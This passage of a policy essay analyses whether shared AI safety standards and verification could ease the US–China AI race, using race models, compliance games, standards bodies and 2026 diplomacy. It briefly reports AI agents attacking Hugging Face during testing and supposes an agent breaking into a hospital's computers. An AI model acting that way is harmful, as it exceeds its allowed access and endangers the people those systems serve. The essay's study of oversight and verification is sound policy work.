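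Standards can spread because companies dislike running two systems. If a government makes a standard compulsory in a large market, a multinational may apply it everywhere, then lobby other governments to impose it on local competitors. The chemical company DuPont did something similar after the United States restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, pressing for a global agreement so that its foreign rivals would face the same rules. An AI developer that has spent money on safety has a similar reason to want its rivals to do the same.

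Small technical agreements can build trust. Governments first signed a framework convention on the ozone layer that required little of them, and the binding Montreal Protocol followed. Cihon worries that laboratories could do harm by publishing everything about their most advanced systems. A laboratory that publicly commits to a standard shows its rivals how it operates without revealing what it has built.

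Standards that benefit every user, like the test method in the game between Japan and Brazil, need little enforcement, but safety standards mostly protect outsiders. Cihon says that such standards, like limits on pollution, need audits, certificates, regulators or demanding customers. ISO's standard for environmental management had all of these. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, although certification could cost over $100,000 per facility. Cihon notes that it still hasn't solved the larger environmental problems.

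The most important limit Cihon identified concerns fundamental research. He found no precedent for a standard governing it and doubted that one would appear without a deliberate effort. Companies have less market incentive to adopt a standard for an activity the further it is from a sale. A hospital can demand a certificate for a chatbot, but no customer buys a half-finished training run. This gap is serious because much of the danger now arises before a sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during testing, which a customer's certificate would probably not have covered.

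### What makes a race dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

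A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. The table applies their formulas to four cases and gives the probability of disaster in each.

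| Teams | µ | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. At an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, for instance, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, so the exception matters only when the risk is already low. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, which gives some support to Cihon's hope for trust if drafting standards together makes governments less hostile.

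Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities never makes the race safer in this model, and usually makes it more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but it cuts corners on safety if the runner-up is close.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Its model adds luck, so a state with a small lead may still lose. Public knowledge of capabilities is then safer than private knowledge, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. A mistaken belief about a rival can also be as dangerous as an accurate one. The paper recalls that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

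A shared standard's effect on the race depends partly on what laboratories must disclose. Disclosing capabilities could ease or intensify the race, depending on how close it is and how much a small lead is worth. Disclosing safety practices is less risky, though even a list of safety tests can give clues about what a laboratory has built.

### When safer technology invites more risk

A standard could also encourage states to use AI sooner by making it safer to use. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

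In one example, enmity is low (0.3) and one state starts ahead. Both states always deploy the most powerful version if each deployment carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20%, both can avoid the most powerful version until they have mastered the technology. So if engineers reduced the risk from 21% to 16%, both states could end up deploying a version they might otherwise have avoided. The exact percentages depend on the numbers chosen for the example, and nobody has measured them for AI.

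Drivers who take corners faster because they have better brakes show the same pattern, which economists call risk compensation. This effect doesn't always outweigh the direct benefit of safer technology. Once the technology is safe enough, any further improvement lowers the total risk, and Stafford and colleagues find that this point comes sooner when enmity is high. The United States and China are probably closer to high enmity than to friendship.

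Their result is a reason to pay attention to what a standard recommends or requires. Guidance on making a model harder to misuse lowers the risk of each release, and developers may respond by releasing more. A rule that forbids release until the model has passed certain tests leaves less room for that response, if developers obey it.

### Two games about complying

Armstrong and colleagues' model also shows why developers might break a rule that requires full safety, even if they would all like to have one. When neither of the two teams in the first row of the table knows any capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has a 25% chance of building a successful AI. If both chose full safety, each would have a 50% chance. But a team that expects its rival to choose full safety can raise its own chance to 54% by cutting its safety level to about 0.82, which reduces the rival's chance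 to 33%.

Suppose two states each decide whether to follow a shared standard for testing models before release. The table shows what one state gets, in arbitrary units, under two assumptions. The assumptions differ only in the reward for skipping the tests while the rival runs them.

| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 | 3 |
| It skips and the rival complies | 4 | 2.5 |
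| It complies and the rival skips | 1 | 1 |
| Both skip | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by skipping safety measures, regardless of what the other does. If the rival complies, skipping yields 4 rather than 3, and if the rival skips, it yields 2 rather than 1. Both therefore skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both complied. Publishing a standard doesn't change these payoffs, so both states still skip.

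A penalty can change these payoffs. Suppose a state that skips is caught with probability p and then loses 2 units. If the rival complies, skipping is worth 4 − 2p on average, which is less than the 3 from complying once p exceeds one half. If the rival skips, skipping is worth 2 − 2p and complying is worth 1, so the threshold is the same. Complying is therefore the better choice in either case once inspectors catch more than half of all violations. With a heavier penalty, they could catch fewer. A loss of 5 units would be enough if p exceeded one fifth.

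False accusations also weaken the standard, because a state that expects punishment even if it complies has less reason to comply. If inspectors catch violations with probability p and wrongly penalise honest states with probability q, complying is the better choice only when p − q exceeds one half. Inspectors who catch 70% of violations but also penalise 25% of honest states would fall short, because the difference is only 45 percentage points.

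The United States and China can punish each other for breaking a shared safety standard, even though no court can fine them both. Suppose a state that catches its rival cheating skips the safety tests from then on. If it always catches cheating, complying is the better choice for the rival as long as the chance of another round is above 50%. If it catches cheating only a quarter of the time, that chance has to be above 80%. The threat is weakest when a government believes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will win for good, because it then expects no later rounds in which it could be punished.

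In the assurance game, by contrast, a state wants to comply if it expects its rival to comply. If r is the probability that the rival complies, complying is worth 1 + 2r on average and skipping is worth 2 + 0.5r, so complying is better when r is above two thirds, even without a penalty. A standard can help by describing an action that each state can show the other, such as admitting evaluators before a release. Stafford and colleagues find a similar situation in part of their model, where each state avoids the riskier version only if it expects the other to do so.

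Which game governments are playing depends mainly on how much a lead is worth. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments give up safety rules for leads that don't last. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and that clear rules often help companies innovate. If he is right, a state that skips the tests gains little and shares in the danger, as in the assurance game.

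There is evidence on the other side. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says that two American companies dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. AI systems that help to build their successors could also make a lead last longer than before. Governments also act on their beliefs about the race, and Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". This suggests that Trump sees a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not Abiri's figures should change his mind.

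### What an outsider can check today

The two games need different kinds of checking. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors have to catch a state that wants to hide something, whereas in the assurance game, a state that complies wants its rival to know, so it will help the inspectors. A method that would never catch a determined cheat may therefore still let an honest developer prove that it complies.

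| Requirement | What an outsider would examine | Does this work now? |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a risk policy and a responsible manager | Documents and interviews | Yes, auditors do this for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| A model reaches a stated score on a known test | The same model, tested again | Partly, because settings and chance affect results |
| The company follows its own rules during training | Staff, systems and records, over months | Only with the company's consent, and few have tried it |
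| Nobody is training a model in secret | Data centres across a whole country | Barely, since evaluators see only the sites they can enter |
| The model is safe | Nothing yet gives a confident answer | No |

The requirements that are easiest to check are the least informative about danger. Cihon expected this problem with advanced research and suggested that its safety standards would need new monitoring methods beyond the usual audits and renewals.

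Within one country, a regulator may be able to manage even the prisoner's dilemma, because it can demand records, interview staff and impose fines. Between rival powers, the same approach would need inspectors whom both governments trust near their most valuable technology. For now, a standard is more likely to reassure two governments willing to comply than to restrain one that isn't.

### The laboratories ask for a slower pace

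In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were AI's growing role in building new AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, including during training, and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

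Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents during training and testing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan.

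Amodei didn't want to wait for legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards together in the meantime, and that this would work better with evaluators in place. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and set a pace for frontier AI development.

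These statements are good evidence that some developers want coordination. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company loses by slowing down alone but gains from a rule that also binds its rivals, so it can sensibly ask for one while still competing hard. But the statements are weak evidence that coordination works, since Amodei would have less need for a law setting a slower pace if companies could already hold each other to one. The evaluators could help show whether companies are keeping to a limit, but somebody has to agree on the limit first.

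### What happens if a rival is left out?

Amodei's plan starts with democratic countries, and he wants to keep restricting chip exports to China so that it doesn't overtake them during a slowdown. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The two games show the harm such an exclusion could do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty that applies only to members doesn't deter a rival outside the standard. The rival skips the tests and gets a payoff of 4, while a member that complies gets 1. The member would get 2 if it abandoned the standard and skipped the tests too. Its companies would soon complain to their government, with some justification, that the standard helps only their competitors.

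Members could avoid this by making it harder for the outsider to profit, for example by limiting trade or chips. Amodei's export controls serve that purpose. They might hold while the outsider remains well behind, but they could also raise enmity, which increases the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. They also rule out a bargain studied in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), in which the leader shares other technical discoveries with the state that is behind, and that state agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology.

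In the assurance game, exclusion does harm by making a state doubt that its rival complies. Suppose a state is 80% confident that its rival complies, because evaluators from both sides visit each other's laboratories. Complying is then worth 2.6 and skipping 2.4. If the visits stop and its confidence falls to 50%, complying is worth 2 and skipping 2.25, so it skips, even if the rival's behaviour has not changed.

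A rival left out of drafting a standard may also have less reason to comply with it. Suppose the standard assumes a way of organising tests that is normal in American laboratories but expensive in Chinese ones, which lowers China's payoff from complying by one unit. China then gets 2 rather than 3 when both comply, which is less than the 2.5 it gets by skipping alone. The assurance game has become a dilemma for China, although nobody intended that and a few different clauses might have prevented it. If a standard is to reduce the pressure to race, a rival therefore needs a place in the inspections, so that each side can trust the other, and some say in the text, so that complying is worthwhile.

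### Could a standard make the race worse?

Some researchers worry that standards make AI cheaper to deploy, which brings in more money and speeds up research. Cihon agrees that standards lower the cost of deployment, but replies that efficiency standards are coming anyway. He argues that safety standards with real enforcement, together with more trust among developers, can offset the pressure to race. This is only half convincing, because companies adopt efficiency standards willingly and safety standards reluctantly, so research may speed up well before safety standards restrain it. But staying out of the committees wouldn't stop the efficiency standards, and would remove some of the people most likely to ask for safety standards.

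Standards may also favour whoever is ahead. If everyone slows down together, the leader stays in the lead, and a small company would find it harder than Anthropic to host a permanent team of evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

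In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, fewer competitors usually means less danger. Stafford and colleagues give a reason not to rely on this, because in their model, when enmity is high, a capable state that is slightly behind is more willing to gamble than one that has caught up. A standard that fixed China just behind the United States could therefore encourage the gambling it was supposed to prevent. Karpf's objection is a strong argument for letting somebody other than the leading company write the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a bad idea.

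The hardest objection to answer is that a standard can create unwarranted confidence. Suppose certificates persuade a state that its rival is 80% likely to comply, when the true figure is 40%. The state complies, expecting 2.6 units, but gets 1.8 on average, whereas skipping would have given it 2.2. When it discovers this, it may distrust the next certificate even if that one is sound. The public could be even worse off if a government relaxes other safeguards because it believes certified models are safe.

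Cihon saw this danger in an AI certification programme that IEEE was developing, which he thought could fail without a way to enforce it. Inspectors can reduce the danger by certifying only what they have seen, such as that a company ran four specific tests on a particular version of its model in March. A rival can use that information, whereas no inspector can yet support a claim that a model is safe. The certificate should also lapse when the developer changes the model.

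## Have rival powers cooperated on AI standards so far?

American and Chinese engineers write AI standards in the same committees, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. This is real cooperation, but most of it requires neither country to give up much, so it is weak evidence of what either would do if following a shared standard meant letting the other catch up.

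### Engineers agree more easily than governments

Technical experts from the United States and China readily work together in transnational standards bodies, but governments are much less willing to agree on global ethical standards for AI. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (Nora von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) explains this difference by who belongs to the organisation, which issues its standards cover, and what "game" the members play when they negotiate.

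SC 42 can illustrate all three. Its working groups consist of experts, many of them engineers. When they define a term, everyone gains from having a single definition, so the situation is something like the game between Japan and Brazil. A meeting of foreign ministers about surveillance involves different people and a different subject, and some of the ministers may prefer no agreement to a compromise.

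Von Ingersleben-Seip calls her empirical analysis preliminary. One difficulty is that the variables tend to change together, because engineers mostly meet to discuss engineering and ministers mostly meet to discuss principles. Finding out which variable matters most would require cases where they vary separately. The ITU is a useful case because governments there have the final say over technical texts.

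Another explanation is that countries want different ethics. Brazil gained by following Japan's method in the game, but if an American rule on political speech were worth nothing to China, China would do better to keep its own rule, and a different committee wouldn't change that. The American and Chinese governments both endorsed the G20's AI principles in 2019, which mention fairness and human-centred values, but they could agree on "fairness" because nobody had to write a test for it.

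This objection is strong for political speech but weaker for safety, because neither government wants an AI agent to shut down its hospitals. It also applies to some technical standards, because engineers who write a test for discrimination make an ethical choice.

Committee work has continued despite the rivalry. In November 2025 SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, met in Chengdu, China. SESEC reports that more than 100 delegates attended, from countries including the United States, China and Russia. Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the scope of a Chinese-chaired subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces. The chair answered their questions, and a small group will try to clarify the scope. SESEC's account draws on a Chinese source and lists only Chinese successes, so it probably leaves out any arguments that China lost.

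An American chairs SC 42, and China leads its project to write guidance on generative AI risks. China needed votes and experts from other members to start the project, though this doesn't show how the United States voted.

Since 2023, cooperation has changed more between governments than between engineers. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that AI first became a topic at a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in 2023. Officials from the two countries held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries also took part in an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments have therefore found some common ground, mostly on preventing disasters rather than on ethics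 in general.

### Two disputes in ITU

Chinese proposals in ITU caused two disputes in 2019, one over facial recognition and the other over the design of the internet.

That December, the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts went beyond technical specifications and recommended uses for the technology. The ITU nonetheless approved several Chinese-led standards on video surveillance. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments with few experts of their own often turn them into policy.

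The other proposal, "New IP", came from Huawei, two Chinese telecommunications operators and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They wanted ITU to work on a new version of the internet's basic protocol, the rules computers use to address and send data. Huawei argued that remote surgery and holographic calls would need faster and more reliable delivery than the existing protocol could guarantee.

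Opponents of New IP included the American and British governments and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers that maintains the existing protocol. The IETF responded in 2020 that it saw no need for a replacement because engineers could extend the existing protocol. Critics also feared that New IP would make it easier for network operators, many of them state-owned, to cut off users. ITU never adopted it as a standard, although some of its ideas later returned under other names.

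The outcomes probably differed largely because of who objected. New IP threatened a system that thousands of companies depend on, and their engineers understood the proposal well enough to argue against it. The surveillance standards mainly affected people who would walk past the cameras, who had no delegation in Geneva to object on their behalf.

New IP also gives some support to von Ingersleben-Seip's idea that membership matters, because governments lined up against each other over a technical subject. Sheehan and Feldgoise say that reports of Chinese participants voting as a bloc tend to come from bodies whose members are governments, such as ITU. But New IP was also political, since it would have changed who controls the internet, so the case doesn't cleanly separate the effect of membership from that of subject matter.

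According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, many companies have stopped taking part in the ITU's technical work or following its standards, partly because its safeguards are weak. Opting out protects an industry from a bad standard if the industry is also the buyer. It protects less well against surveillance standards, because the buyer is often a police force that likes what the standard allows.

### Can trade law turn an ITU standard against foreign firms?

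According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, China can push a domestic standard through the ITU and then use trade law to justify imposing it on foreign companies in its own market. Bucknall and colleagues repeat the claim. Neither names a product or company to which this has happened.

The legal reasoning is partly right. Any state can join ITU, so its standards have a good claim to count as international under the WTO committee's principles, though a critic could argue that the process wasn't impartial. Suppose China, citing safety, required household robots to pass a test based on ITU's recommendation for benchmarking foundation models. If an American manufacturer complained, the US government would have to overcome the WTO agreement's presumption in favour of such rules.

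The agreement allows exceptions, so both accounts overstate it when they say it requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. It also doesn't oblige China or any other country to make an ITU standard compulsory, and it probably doesn't cover online chatbots.

ITU approval therefore makes a Chinese rule easier to defend, but China could have written the rule without it. The rule would apply only in China unless other countries copied it. Foreign governments can reduce the risk by sending people to ITU to improve or block bad drafts, but this is harder once their companies have left.

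### What could rivals share safely?

A government might agree that a shared safety standard would help and still refuse to work on it with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks that could justify the refusal:

- The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival more than it helps oneself.
- It might reveal secrets about other technology, such as weaknesses in a power grid's computers.
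- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these risks to four areas of safety research. The table gives an example of each area and a main reason for caution.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Less difficult |
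| Protocols | A common format for incident reports | A government or company bends the text to its own advantage | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or research software | A rival uses them to build something dangerous | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons | The work reveals national security information | More difficult |

Verification checks a claim that somebody has already made, whereas evaluation finds out something new. If China says it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, a verifier needs to learn only whether that is true. An evaluator testing what the model can do might also discover an ability that its own developer had missed, and the rival would then know about it too.

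Verification still carries risks. If Chinese and American engineers designed a monitoring device together, either team might secretly build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of a fixed resolution. An AI inspector could similarly receive an instrument that measures only computing power, though engineers have only begun to develop one.

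The best precedent in the paper is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when work by the United States and the Soviet Union on a measurement method helped make a limit on weapons acceptable. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but Washington hadn't ratified it, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In the experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The scientists compared their methods, the governments agreed on how to check the limit, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

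Protocols are the easiest area for cooperation because they mostly describe practices everyone already knows, so a rival gives away little by agreeing to them. For the same reason, they may not change much. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but leave most of the benefits for later work, so their verdicts don't show which area deserves the most effort. Verification looks the most valuable for reducing the pressure to race, because each side needs to know whether the other complies.

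The paper's conclusion about evaluations also leaves room for some exchange. An American institute could tell a Chinese one how many times to repeat a test and which settings to record, without revealing the test's questions about pathogens. That would be closer to sharing a protocol than to running an evaluation together.

### What the governments agreed in 2026

The Trump administration held its first dialogue with China on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks. Yicai relayed the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement on 24 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the meeting, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Including AI in the trade talks gives it the attention of powerful officials, but disputes over tariffs and chips could also disrupt the AI discussions.

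The leaders then made the dialogue permanent at their summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to establish a channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Given this difference over terms, the governments may also need some time to agree on what counts as an incident.

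The United States and China will have to define an AI incident before their planned channel for reporting them is of much use. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason to call would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Suppose an American agent enters a Chinese hospital's computers, copies nothing and leaves. The United States would have to call under Triolo's test but not under Chan's. If the hospital found the intrusion first, Beijing might take it for an American attack.

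A standard could help the two governments share information about AI incidents. Triolo says both would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Bucknall and colleagues recommend a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what information to share and with whom. The two governments could borrow definitions from SC 42's project on incident reporting without waiting for the finished standard.

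Even a well-designed communication channel works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

The US and China came closest to putting standards on the agenda while preparing for the November talks. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could lead to a common test method, but Bessent didn't promise one.

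Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that the US government hadn't yet published its own account.

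Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. The two rival governments agreed on an ethical principle, which goes somewhat against the pattern von Ingersleben-Seip found. But a standard would have to define what level of involvement is enough, since a general who approves 200 targets a minute on a computer's advice is also "involved".

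United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It isn't clear whether that round went ahead or what it produced. Three days before it was due, Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would move the dialogue from reporting accidents to preventing them, and a shared standard for what developers do before release could affect a company's plans.

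### Has any of this slowed the race?

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries state common aims and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do something together. By these definitions, the agreement on military AI is coordination and the drafting in SC 42 is collaboration. Neither is evidence that a developer behaved differently.

The closest thing to a shared standard on releasing models is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed them alongside American companies. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds, so one may release a model that another would have to withhold. Several leading Chinese developers have also signed separate safety commitments from the China Academy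 of Information and Communications Technology.

Showing that a shared standard had reduced racing would require a case in which a developer delayed a release or stopped a training run because of it. None of the committee projects, commitments or agreements described here provides such a case. The American order of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw two models, but that was an export control imposed by one government. Companies rarely publish all their reasons for a delay, so a standard could have had some influence that outsiders can't see.

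Most of the cooperation so far between the United States and China would also make sense if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. A common vocabulary helps both countries even if both intend to skip safety tests. Warning a rival about an escaped AI agent also helps the country that sends the warning, because it may prevent retaliation. Neither kind of cooperation shows whether the United States would hold back a powerful model because China had done so.

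Both governments still seem to expect to compete. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times quotes Chan as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates the talks. If both are right, the talks could become harder as the gap closes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is also when the leader has the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.
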